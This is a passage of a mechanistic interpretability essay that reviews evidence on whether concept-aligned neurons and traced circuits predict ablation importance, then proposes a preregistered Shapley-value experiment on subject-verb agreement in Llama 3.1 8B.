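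Redundancy complicates all of these results. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the findings of Morcos and colleagues for single ablations, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they ablated neurons cumulatively. This could happen if selective neurons compensate for one another. Selectivity may also matter more for simpler features, since Ukita found in 2018 that ablating filters selective for edge orientation did more harm than ablating less selective ones.

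In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by adding a term to the training objective that discourages class selectivity. Networks did not need selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that strongly suppressing selectivity from the start of training did more harm than suppressing it after a few passes through the data. Selective neurons might therefore help a network learn but be dispensable afterwards. These experiments test whether a network needs selective neurons at all, and a network that could have managed without them may still rely on the ones it has.

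### Recent tests

More recent work tests groups of neurons in larger models. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) studies neurons that respond to the same concept in speech and in text, such as an angry voice and a written description of anger. In ten of twelve cases, deactivating a task's concept neurons reduced accuracy on that task before an equally large deactivation reduced accuracy on any unrelated task. Descriptions that used synonyms selected largely the same neurons, and deactivating those had nearly the same effect, so the neurons don't just track one word. This is good evidence that concept neurons as a group matter for the matching task, but it doesn't show that the best-matching neuron in the group matters most.

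Studies of other components are less encouraging. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranks attention heads by how closely their activity matches brain recordings from people doing the same task. These rankings were only weakly associated with attribution-patching scores, and removing the top-ranked heads did far less damage than removing the heads that contribute most to the task. The study tests matches to brain signals rather than to named concepts, but it also cites work by Opiełka and colleagues, who separated representations that encode a concept from those that causally support performance.

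How often a unit fires can also be a poor guide to its causal importance. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares firing rates with causal importance, estimated by attribution patching, for features from 20 sparse autoencoders. The overall rank correlation was 0.24, but it was positive only because one of the four autoencoder designs had a correlation of 0.74, which the paper attributes to how that design selects active features. In the other three, the correlations ranged from −0.70 to −0.10, so rarely active features were more likely to be causal.

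Some studies can't test whether neurons that match a concept are the ones that matter, because they define concept neurons by their importance. *NEAT* (2025) starts with a list of words that represent a concept, such as hate, and zeroes each neuron in turn. The "concept neurons" are those whose removal changes the probabilities of these words the most. These neurons matter for the concept by definition, regardless of what activates them.

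### Why a good match can have little effect

The mismatch has a simple cause. A neuron's match with a concept depends on its activation a, while its effect also depends on the column w through which it writes to the residual stream. The neuron's attribution-patching score, which approximates the effect of ablating it, can be written as

Δa · (w · g)

where Δa is the neuron's activation minus its replacement value and g is the gradient of the metric with respect to the residual stream. Take a neuron whose activation is 3 on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones, and suppose the ablation sets it to 0. If w · g is 0.5, the neuron adds 1.5 to the metric on plural subjects. If w · g is −0.5, it subtracts 1.5, and if w · g is 0, it does nothing. All three neurons match "plural" equally well.

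Training is unlikely to produce a detector that has no use at all, but a plural detector may be useful for something other than choosing a verb. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work that found that activation patterns can also miss features that have a desired effect on the output, and that intervening on a feature can change behaviour in ways that the contexts activating it don't predict.

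A single label also fails when a neuron responds to several concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examined this in four language models, using "neuron" loosely to mean a coordinate of a layer's hidden state. In GPT-2, the 30% of neurons most active on positive film reviews and the 30% most active on negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

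They found that a neuron often responds to different concepts at different strengths. For instance, one neuron's typical activation differs between technology and business news stories. For each concept, they took the range within 2.5 standard deviations of the neuron's mean activation for that concept and set the neuron to zero only when its activation fell inside that range. The table shows the change in accuracy on news categories, in percentage points, for three of the models.

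| Model | Share of the layer selected | Target category, whole neurons | Other categories, whole neurons | Target category, ranges | Other categories, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50% | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2 | 50% | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |

The two methods damage the target category about equally because the range covers nearly all of the neuron's activations on that category. They differ on the other categories, where the range-based method did less damage in GPT-2 and Llama. A neuron's importance for one concept can therefore differ from its importance for another, even when both concepts activate it.

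The ranges overlap heavily, though. If a second category's mean is one standard deviation away and its spread is the same, 93% of its activations still fall inside the first category's range. Even at three standard deviations, 31% do. This overlap may be why Llama still lost 48 points on the other categories. Haider and colleagues also masked a third to a half of a layer at once, so their results don't show what any one neuron contributes.

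In the BERT and GPT-2 rows, the same rule selected the same share of neurons, but ablating them reduced accuracy on the target category more than three times as much in GPT-2 as in BERT. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may encode concepts less redundantly. Whatever the reason, how closely a neuron matches a category doesn't determine how much the model depends on it.

### What a circuit could add

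A circuit includes the connections that a concept score ignores. The edges into a neuron may predict its concept, while the edges out of it may predict its importance. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a model's weights. For each feature, it calculates which tokens the feature responds to and which it promotes. It also calculates how the feature changes what a position attends to and how much later positions attend to that position. A feature can have a precise role in directing attention without responding to or promoting a recognisable token, and a concept label would miss that role. The paper then tests these predictions by intervening on features.

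Incoming weights also contain information about importance, so the division isn't strict. Zhou and colleagues found that the total absolute size of a filter's weights predicted how much ablating it damaged both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-hit class. None of their concept or class measures predicted both. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that the distribution of a neuron's incoming weights indicates its importance. This is probably because large incoming weights tend to produce large activations, so ablating the neuron removes more. Weight size also provides information that selectivity doesn't, since Morcos and colleagues found the two unrelated in one network and negatively correlated in another. But weight size wasn't a reliable guide to importance in Dixit and colleagues' digit classifiers.

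Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, come closest to combining concepts with connections. They trace circuits in image classifiers, starting from neurons that are unusually active on a given picture. An edge to a neuron in the next layer has to pass two tests:

- Sensitivity: setting the first neuron to zero must cause a large fall in the second neuron's activation, compared with the falls in other neurons.
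- Semantic flow: the pictures that activate the first neuron most must overlap more than average with those that activate the second.

In ResNet-50, ablating all the neurons in a picture's circuits lowered the average logit from 17.17 to 6.41. Ablating equally many random neurons lowered it only to 15.66, and ablating equally many neurons outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. The contrast was smaller in MobileNetV3, where ablating the circuits lowered the logit from 17.34 to 12.95 and ablating random neurons lowered it to 15.01.

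These ablations show that the circuits contain important neurons, but they don't show that the concepts or the edges identify them. The search starts from highly active neurons, and zeroing one of these usually has a larger effect than zeroing a less active one. A fairer control would use neurons that are equally active on the picture but fail one of the two tests. Every edge has to pass both tests, so the results can't separate the effect of matching concepts from the effect of causal influence. Loosening the sensitivity threshold admitted more connections but didn't increase the damage, which suggests that circuit membership alone is a weak predictor of how much a neuron matters.

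The semantic test may exclude important edges. A wheel detector could be essential to a neuron that recognises ambulances, yet the pictures that activate the two most strongly could have little overlap, because most wheels aren't on ambulances. The method also leaves out inhibition, because it sets negative sensitivities to zero. Its edges measure effects on the next layer rather than on the class the network chooses, so they don't directly predict a neuron's importance for a metric.

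Kwon and colleagues test a ranking of edges. In the last block of ResNet-50, removing the edges with the highest sensitivity consistently reduced performance, and adding them back improved it. But a gradient-based method produced slightly steeper performance curves, and ranking edges isn't the same as ranking neurons. In another test, the network mistook a dog for a soccer ball, and zeroing a circuit associated with soccer balls raised the logit of the correct breed. This is the kind of effect a concept circuit should help predict, but the result comes from a single image.

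### Are the labels reliable enough?

One could object that concept labels are too unstable for any of these comparisons to be fair. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how much a label can depend on the pictures used to find it. For IoU, they bound the error at

√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

where n is the number of pictures in which the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both, and δ is the allowed probability of a larger error. For a search over many concepts, δ has to be divided by the number of concepts. With 1,000 concepts, 95% confidence and an n of 200, each score could be off by 0.16, and the chosen concept could score 0.33 below the best one. That is more than most of the average scores reported above. Getting each score within 0.05 would take an n of about 2,100. These are worst-case limits,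 and typical errors are smaller, but rare concepts can easily have too few pictures.

Yan and colleagues also randomly resampled their pictures 100 times and relabelled neurons in ResNet-50 each time. Network Dissection gave fairly stable, concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect, which replaces the outlines with a model trained on images and text, gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering".

A label can stay the same across resamples and still be wrong. Yan and colleagues imagine a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy lungs but actually responds to markings used by one hospital. If the markings and cloudy lungs always appear together in the images, every resample will produce the same mistaken label. They also define faithfulness only as similarity between a concept and a neuron's activations, which doesn't measure the effect of ablating the neuron.

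Unstable scores weaken the observed correlation between alignment and importance. A score's reliability is its correlation with a repeat measurement on new data, and the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a true correlation of 0.7 and reliabilities of 0.5 for alignment and 0.8 for importance, researchers would observe only 0.44. Some of the weak links between concepts and ablation damage may therefore be stronger than they look.

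But noise can't explain all of the mismatch. Class selectivity uses the dataset's own labels and doesn't require a search through hundreds of candidate concepts, yet it still predicted damage poorly. Random error also pulls a correlation towards zero without reversing its sign, so it can't explain why Morcos and colleagues found that more selective filters mattered less in some early layers.

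## How to test the link directly

No published study appears to have compared a circuit's predictions with neuron Shapley values in a large language model. The experiment proposed here would do so, but it has no results yet. Researchers would find a circuit on one set of prompts, commit to the neuron ranking it implies, and then estimate Shapley values on other prompts. They would start with a network whose circuit they already know, because a failure there would expose a fault in the procedure. They would then test subject-verb agreement in a model with 8 billion parameters.

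### Existing tests for circuits

The closest published tests grade whole circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three claims about an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
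- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change its output more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. None of the four circuits found in trained transformers passed the equivalence test. A circuit that continues repeated sequences passed the other two tests, and one that completes code documentation passed only minimality. The two GPT-2 small circuits, one for identifying who receives an object and one for choosing a later year, passed none. About half the edges of the later-year circuit could be removed without making it less faithful, so membership in that circuit is weak evidence that an edge matters.

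Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But the code-documentation circuit failed when the random circuits could also include its own edges. The result can therefore depend on the comparison set, and this will also be true of any test of a ranking.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a declared set of questions about the network. Faithfulness covers only one kind of question, about the circuit as a whole, so a faithful circuit can still give wrong answers about individual neurons. *Position* (2026) criticizes papers for reporting faithfulness or completeness in support of causal claims without stating the assumptions behind those claims. It asks authors to list their assumptions,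 test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. One assumption here is that the replacement value represents a missing neuron, which researchers can test by changing the value.

### Committing to a prediction

The main run can use the set-up of Arora and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 8B, 300 pairs of sentences for finding the circuit and 40 other pairs for measuring importance. It has five steps:

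1. Fix the metric, the replacement value, the prediction rule, the statistics and the pass marks.
2. Find the circuit on the 300 discovery pairs.
3. Calculate a predicted importance for every candidate neuron and publish the ranking.
4. Estimate the candidates' Shapley values on the held-out pairs.
5. Run the planned comparisons and report all of them.

The metric should be the logit difference, because coarser measures can hide real effects. In experiments on three models, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found that more than 96% of its comparisons of generated text were exactly zero, because the intervention was rarely strong enough to change the most likely token. The paper attributes these zeros to the measurement's limited resolution and doesn't count them as evidence of no effect.

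The prediction rule should forecast the quantity that the experiment measures. Influence scores give every neuron on a path full credit, whereas Shapley values split the credit. In a linearised graph there is an exact way to correct for this. A path delivers its contribution only if every neuron on it is intact, so it is an all-or-nothing group, and the Shapley value divides its contribution equally among its members. This gives

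predicted φᵢ = Σ cᵣ / kᵣ, summed over all paths r that pass through neuron i

where cᵣ is the signed contribution of path r and kᵣ is the number of candidate neurons on it. In the earlier example, where u feeds w, w contributes 10 and a parallel neuron p contributes 8, the rule predicts 5 for u, 5 for w and 8 for p, which are the correct Shapley values. The rule still can't anticipate backup neurons or changes in attention, because the linearised graph leaves them out.

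The test should ablate each neuron at every position in the sentence at once. Arora and colleagues count one neuron at two positions as two nodes, so their circuit of about 200 nodes may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons. The predictions for a neuron's different positions can be added because no path passes through the same MLP layer twice.

Researchers have to fix these choices early because seven choices with only two options each allow 128 different analyses. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices in circuit analysis and concludes that the evidence doesn't hold up when researchers make different but defensible choices. A reasonable compromise is to name one main analysis and a few alternatives in advance. For example, two ways of finding the circuit, two replacement values and two prediction rules make eight analyses, and the researchers would publish all eight.

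The circuit also depends on which prompts are in the discovery set. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled their prompts 100 times and reran the search each time. The circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for a stable circuit. Stability alone is not enough. In a one-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Llama model, subject-verb agreement circuits changed less than the others when the researchers varied the search settings, but they gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. These circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks, and neuron circuits may vary more. It would be sensible to average the predicted scores over 100 resampled searches and freeze the average.

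### A trial run with a known circuit

Transformers trained to follow a known program are good for a trial run, because the right prediction can be worked out from the program. Researchers can ablate the program's steps in every combination (only 32 for a five-step program) and calculate each step's exact Shapley value. They then run the full procedure on the transformer and check whether it recovers the same ranking. Only six of the 17 models that Gupta and colleagues tabulated are suitable, because the trial needs components that differ in importance.

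These components are heads and MLP blocks, so the trial can't show how the procedure handles thousands of neurons. A second trial could use a weight-sparse transformer, where a 12-node circuit is small enough to compute exact Shapley values for individual neurons and channels. If the predicted ranking fails in both trials, there is no reason to do millions of runs on a larger model.

A third trial should use networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such comparisons because many interpretability methods return plausible explanations even for untrained networks. Twenty random networks are enough for a simple test. If the trained network does better than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The rule could also make good predictions in a random network, because weights determine what neurons do with or without training. That would show that the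 rule captures how networks work in general, but not that the circuit describes a learned mechanism for agreement.

### Choosing the players

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, far too many to score in full. Suppose that the experiment scores 300 of them and leaves the attention heads alone. The remaining neurons still have to be either intact or ablated, and the choice changes the game. If K is the set of candidates and N is the set of all neurons, the candidates' values add up to

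v(N) − v(N∖K) if the other neurons stay intact

v(K) − v(∅) if the other neurons are ablated

When K is the circuit itself, the first total depends on its completeness and the second on its faithfulness.

Individual values can change even more than the totals. In the six-neuron game described earlier, B and C are redundant, and each has a Shapley value of 3. If B is a candidate and C is not, B's value is 0 when C is intact and 6 when C is ablated. D and E are both needed, so if D is a candidate and E is not, D's value is 6 when E is intact and 0 when E is ablated. A circuit could therefore rank the neurons correctly for one game and incorrectly for the other.

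The version with the other neurons intact should be the main one, because it is closer to normal use and shows which neurons the working model depends on. The version with the others ablated would be a valuable second run, because it shows how the candidates work by themselves. Researchers can also estimate the candidates' values in the full game by placing all 458,752 neurons in random order and measuring the metric just before and just after reaching each candidate, which takes two runs per candidate. But if Llama stops working after losing a small share of its neurons, as Inception-v3 does, most of these runs would measure a network that has already failed.

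The 300 candidates should include neurons from outside the circuit, so that the experiment can find important neurons that the circuit omits. One possible mix is the 200 or so circuit neurons, 50 near misses that resemble them in layer and activation, and 50 neurons drawn at random from the rest. The random neurons test whether neurons left out of the circuit really are irrelevant.

However, testing fifty random neurons can't rule out that there are many exceptions. Even if none of the fifty has a measurable effect, up to about 6% of all outsiders, or more than 27,000 neurons, could still have one (with 95% confidence). Ablating the outsiders in groups of 1,000 would help, and takes only about 460 runs per prompt, or roughly 18,000 runs for 40 prompts. Any group whose ablation does noticeable damage is worth examining more closely. This screen could still miss neurons whose opposite effects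 cancel within a group.

### The cost

Each random order requires one run for every candidate, so the main experiment needs

300 neurons × 1,000 orders × 40 prompts = 12 million forward passes

Because the prompts are a few words long, a pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, and the whole experiment takes about 10¹⁸. In theory, one modern accelerator could finish in about an hour or less, although inefficiencies might stretch this to several hours or more. The early stopping that Ghorbani and Zou used wouldn't save much computation, since the network keeps most of its neurons throughout. Adding the second game would double the computation.

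It may be better to use the same amount of computation to test more prompts with fewer orders each. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect typically varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. If neurons vary as much, 40 prompts leave a standard error of about 8% of the mean, however many orders the researchers try. Using 400 prompts with 100 orders each would reduce this to 2.5%. The error from sampling orders would stay the same if each prompt gets its own orders. But scores for individual prompts would be noisier, so researchers who also want to compare rankings prompt by prompt should keep 1,000 orders for some prompts.

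### Measuring agreement

Top-k precision is the share of the k neurons predicted to matter most that are also in the measured top k. It is easy to understand, but it treats a near miss like a complete failure. Suppose the 30 most important neurons include 15 with importance scores of 0.5 and 15 with scores of 0.1. The 30 neurons predicted from the circuit include all of the first 15, plus 15 others with scores of only 0.04. Precision is 50%, but the predicted neurons have a total importance of 8.1, which is 90% of the total for the best 30. The experiment should report both precision and this share of importance. It should also score supporting and opposing neurons separately, so that their values don't cancel.

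Rank correlation uses the whole list, so when most neurons do almost nothing, it barely depends on whether the circuit ranks the important ones correctly. Ghorbani and Zou found that nearly all filters had values close to zero, and the same is likely here. Suppose only 30 of the 300 candidates have real effects and noise determines the order of the other 270. A circuit that places those 30 above the rest and in the correct order will have an expected Spearman correlation of only 0.271. If it places the same 30 above the rest but in random order, the expected correlation is 0.270.

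The mix of candidates can also make the correlation misleadingly high. If two thirds of the candidates come from the circuit and all of them matter more than any candidate outside it, a prediction based only on circuit membership reaches a correlation of 0.82. Researchers should therefore calculate a separate correlation within the circuit. With 200 neurons, its standard error is about 0.07 when the true correlation is zero, so a weak correlation such as 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The correlation among neurons that clearly matter is also worth reporting. To avoid selecting and ranking these neurons on the same noise, researchers can use half of the held-out prompts to choose them and the other half to rank them.

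### Correcting for noise

As with concept scores, noise in either ranking lowers the correlation between them. To estimate the reliabilities, researchers can repeat the circuit search on a new sample of prompts and correlate the two sets of predictions, then do the same for the Shapley values. Suppose these reliabilities are 0.64 and 0.81. The highest correlation they could expect to observe is

√(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72

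An observed correlation of 0.50 then corresponds to 0.50/0.72 = 0.69 without noise.

Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting one set of prompts in half and correlating the results. Each half is noisier than the full set, so the correlation between halves, r, understates the full set's reliability. The corrected estimate is 2r/(1 + r), which gives a reliability of 0.81 when the halves correlate at 0.68.

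The right correction also depends on the claim. The 0.69 estimates how well a perfectly measured circuit would predict perfectly measured importance. If the claim is about one particular frozen circuit, the circuit's errors are part of what the experiment tests, so only the noise in the Shapley values should be removed, which gives 0.50/√0.81 = 0.56. This is also the relevant figure for an engineer who has to act on the circuit's predictions, errors included. The formula assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, which is another reason to use separate prompts, and it is only approximate for ranks. Researchers should always report the uncorrected value too.

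### Baselines harder than chance

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so two random sets of 200 share 200 × 200 / 458,752 = 0.09 neurons on average. An overlap of two neurons would be far above chance, but useless for predicting importance. Any method that favours active neurons in the right layers could produce a larger overlap. The random sets in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* matched the circuits in size and type of component, but not in layer or activation.

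Four comparisons would be harder to beat:

- Same layers: shuffle the predicted scores among candidates in the same layer. This tests whether the prediction contains more than the depth of each neuron.
- Same activation: shuffle the scores among candidates whose activations change by similar amounts between the paired prompts.
- Shuffled edges: take two edges that run between the same pair of layers, swap their targets, and repeat this across the graph. Each neuron keeps its number of connections but loses its particular partners.
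- Another task: rank the same candidates with the circuit for a different behaviour.

Shuffling the circuit's edges is the most direct way to test whether the connections between neurons help predict importance. If the rewired graph predicts importance equally well, the original graph's accuracy came from its list of neurons and their strengths. The edges from neurons to the output should stay in place at first, because shuffling them would also destroy the information about each neuron's direct effect.

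The other task should be closely related to the first. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found almost no overlap between the neuron circuits of most pairs of tasks. The exception was two sets of questions from the same science benchmark. Outperforming the circuit for two-digit addition would therefore prove little. Agreement between a noun and "this" or "these" would be a tougher comparison, because it also depends on whether the noun is plural.

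Following Shi and colleagues, researchers could generate 100 reference rankings with each shuffling method and test whether the circuit beats more than 90% of all rankings the method could produce. To pass at the 5% significance level, the circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100. The shuffles use existing Shapley values, so they require no new runs of the model.

A large effect can still fail a specificity control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, the top-ranked components concentrated an effect by a factor of 2.85, but the specificity control gave 0.57 and 1.85, both below the 2.0 required to pass. The paper concludes that this estimator shows concentration, but not that the components are specific to the variable under study.

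### Does the circuit add anything?

A circuit's ranking may beat every shuffle and still add nothing to scores that take less compute. Gradient scores already combine the change in a neuron's activation with the output's sensitivity to that change, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates with noun-verb agreement. The circuit uses much of the same information, so its ranking has to outperform both activation size and gradient scores.

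One way to measure the improvement is to fit the Shapley values first with only the scores that take little compute, then with the circuit's prediction added. The increase in R², the share of variance explained, is the circuit's contribution. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) similarly proposes that statisticians define a measure of variance explained for circuits.

For example, suppose the circuit and the gradient score each correlate at 0.6 with the Shapley values. The gradient score alone explains 36% of the variance in those values. If the two predictors correlate at 0.9 with each other, adding the circuit raises this only to 38%. If they correlate at 0.5, it rises to 48%. The circuit is equally accurate in both cases, but it adds much new information only in the second. Researchers should fit the weights on some neurons and calculate the explained variance (R²) on others, because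 an extra predictor always appears to help on the neurons used for fitting.

The gradient scores must be accurate, or the circuit will look more informative merely because it corrects their errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compared attribution patching with measured effects in several models and found Kendall rank correlations from 0.35 to 0.72. One attention head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching. A correction that accounts for the changing gradient moved it to 12th. The comparison should therefore include integrated gradients and RelP, averaged over the same prompts used for the circuit.

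Measured single-ablation effects are another important baseline. For 300 neurons and 40 prompts, they take only 12,000 runs, a thousandth as many as the Shapley estimates. If the ablation effects predict the Shapley values on the held-out prompts better than the circuit does, an engineer who only needs the ranking has little reason to trace a circuit.

Concept alignment can serve as a third predictor, alongside the circuit and the gradient scores. The concept is "plural subject", and the dataset already records which subjects are plural, so researchers don't have to search for the best label or allow for labelling error. They can calculate the mutual information between each candidate neuron's activation at the subject and whether the subject is plural, then compare it with the size of the neuron's Shapley value. They have to ignore the value's sign, because a plural detector may either promote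 or oppose the right verb. They should also report results separately for neurons that act at the subject, since a neuron that acts only at the verb may score zero on this measure and still matter.

The concept scores need a correction for multiple tests, such as dividing the significance level by the number of neurons. Without one, about 15 of 300 neurons with no relationship to number would pass a 5% significance test, as would about 23,000 across the whole model. The scores also need a comparison with a random network, because some alignment with a concept can come from the words in the input without any learned detector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that a simple classifier could detect the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a language model with random weights.

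### Changing the metric

A circuit should have its clearest advantage over a list of importance scores when the metric changes. The scores apply to one metric, but a circuit is supposed to explain how each neuron affects the output, so it should be able to predict how the ranking of neurons changes under a new metric.

For example, the original metric could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which measures grammatical number. The new one could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "were", which measures tense. Suppose a late neuron raises the logits of "are" and "were" by 2 each and does not change the logit of "is". It contributes 2 to the number metric and nothing to the tense metric. A neuron that raises only the logit of "are" by 2 contributes 2 to both. To predict the changes, researchers replace the output at the end of each path with the new logit difference and recalculate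 the predicted values. They publish the predicted changes before looking at the measurements.

The test adds no forward passes if the original runs save the logits of all three words. Shapley values are additive across metrics, so the change in a neuron's value equals its Shapley value for the difference between the two metrics. Researchers should first divide each metric by the total that the candidates contribute to it. Otherwise, every neuron would seem more important under a metric with larger numbers. If that total is close to zero, they need a different metric.

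The prompts need to vary in tense, for instance by starting some with "Yesterday" and others with "Today". If both sentences in a pair are about today and differ only in number, a neuron that detects tense has the same activation on both, so swapping its value between them will make it look irrelevant. Mean ablation over a varied set of prompts avoids this problem. The circuit also has to include paths for both metrics. A circuit traced only for number can predict which of its neurons will become less important, but not which neurons outside it will become more important.

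The forecast has to beat three simpler ones. The easiest to beat is that nothing changes. The second is that late neurons change more than early ones, a pattern Dixit and colleagues found in the experts of Mixtral-8x7B. In the first six layers, the experts' contributions were highly correlated across all tasks, while in later layers the correlations between arithmetic, language and factual knowledge dropped sharply. The hardest to beat is a gradient score recalculated for the new metric, which takes one extra backward pass per prompt. If this score forecasts the shift as well as the circuit does, the circuit isn't needed to predict the change, though it may still help people understand it.

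### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A prediction could fail because the circuit is wrong, or because the network responds to damage in ways that a correct circuit doesn't cover. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The immediate effect partly reflects disruption to other regions, so it doesn't isolate what the silenced region does. In a language model, four further measurements can distinguish between the likely causes.

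**Pairwise ablation** subtracts the two single-ablation effects from the effect of ablating both neurons. If both neurons support the behaviour, a positive result means they are redundant and a negative result means they depend on each other. In the six-neuron game, B and C give 6 − 0 − 0 = 6, while D and E give 6 − 6 − 6 = −6. Testing all 44,850 pairs of 300 neurons on 40 prompts would take about 1.8 million runs. Starting with the neurons for which the predictions were most wrong takes fewer runs. Researchers can remove one such neuron and measure which other neurons' ablation effects grow, as Gong and colleagues did for attention heads.

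Researchers can measure a neuron's direct effect by ablating it while freezing later heads and neurons at their normal outputs. If the circuit predicts this effect correctly but not the effect of ordinary ablation, then it describes the direct route correctly and the error comes from how later parts respond. Researchers can then unfreeze the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the later MLPs one at a time to see which accounts for the difference.

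One test is to repeat the measurement with different ablation values, such as the mean, zero and the value from the paired prompt. If the neuron is important under only one of them, the disagreement may come from the choice of replacement. Méloux and colleagues altered prompts by adding noise to the inputs of GPT-2 small, and the components they identified changed with the strength of the noise, so it is worth trying several strengths of an intervention as well as several types.

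One test is to score neuron importance on each prompt separately. If the circuit predicts these scores but not the average over the whole task, the mistake was to compare a local explanation with an average score. If it predicts neither, averaging isn't the cause of the mismatch.

Researchers can use these checks to explain a failure, but they shouldn't use them to reclassify it as a success. If they find that the circuit works with frozen attention, for example, they should publish that as a new prediction and test it on fresh prompts.

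### What each result would mean

The pass marks below are suggestions, but it is important that researchers set them before seeing the Shapley values. A prediction passes a shuffled baseline if it beats at least 96 of 100 reference rankings. The experiment counts as informative only if both reliabilities are at least 0.6. A failure on the main analysis still counts as a failure even if one of the alternative analyses succeeds.

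| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The ranking fails in the trial networks with known circuits | The procedure is at fault, and the 8B run can't test the link |
| Either reliability is below 0.6 | Inconclusive; collect more prompts or orders |
| The ranking beats every baseline, improves on gradient scores and forecasts the change of metric | Strong support for prediction from circuits, for this model and task |
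| It finds the top neurons but doesn't rank neurons within the circuit | The circuit predicts which neurons matter, but not how much |
| Graphs with shuffled edges do equally well | Failure of the circuit as a graph; the list of neurons carries the prediction |
| It adds nothing to activation size and gradient scores | Failure to improve on cheaper methods, even if the correlation is high |
| It predicts the original ranking but not the change of metric | The circuit captures importance for one metric but doesn't support forecasts for others |
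| Concept alignment predicts importance equally well, and the circuit adds nothing to it | For this task, knowing what activates a neuron is enough |
| It works with downstream parts frozen but not in the ordinary test | The circuit describes the intact model but misses how the model responds to damage |
| It works on single prompts but not on the task average | The circuit is a local explanation |
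| It doesn't beat the layer-matched or activation-matched baseline, although both reliabilities are high | Failure: the circuit doesn't predict neuron importance in this setting |
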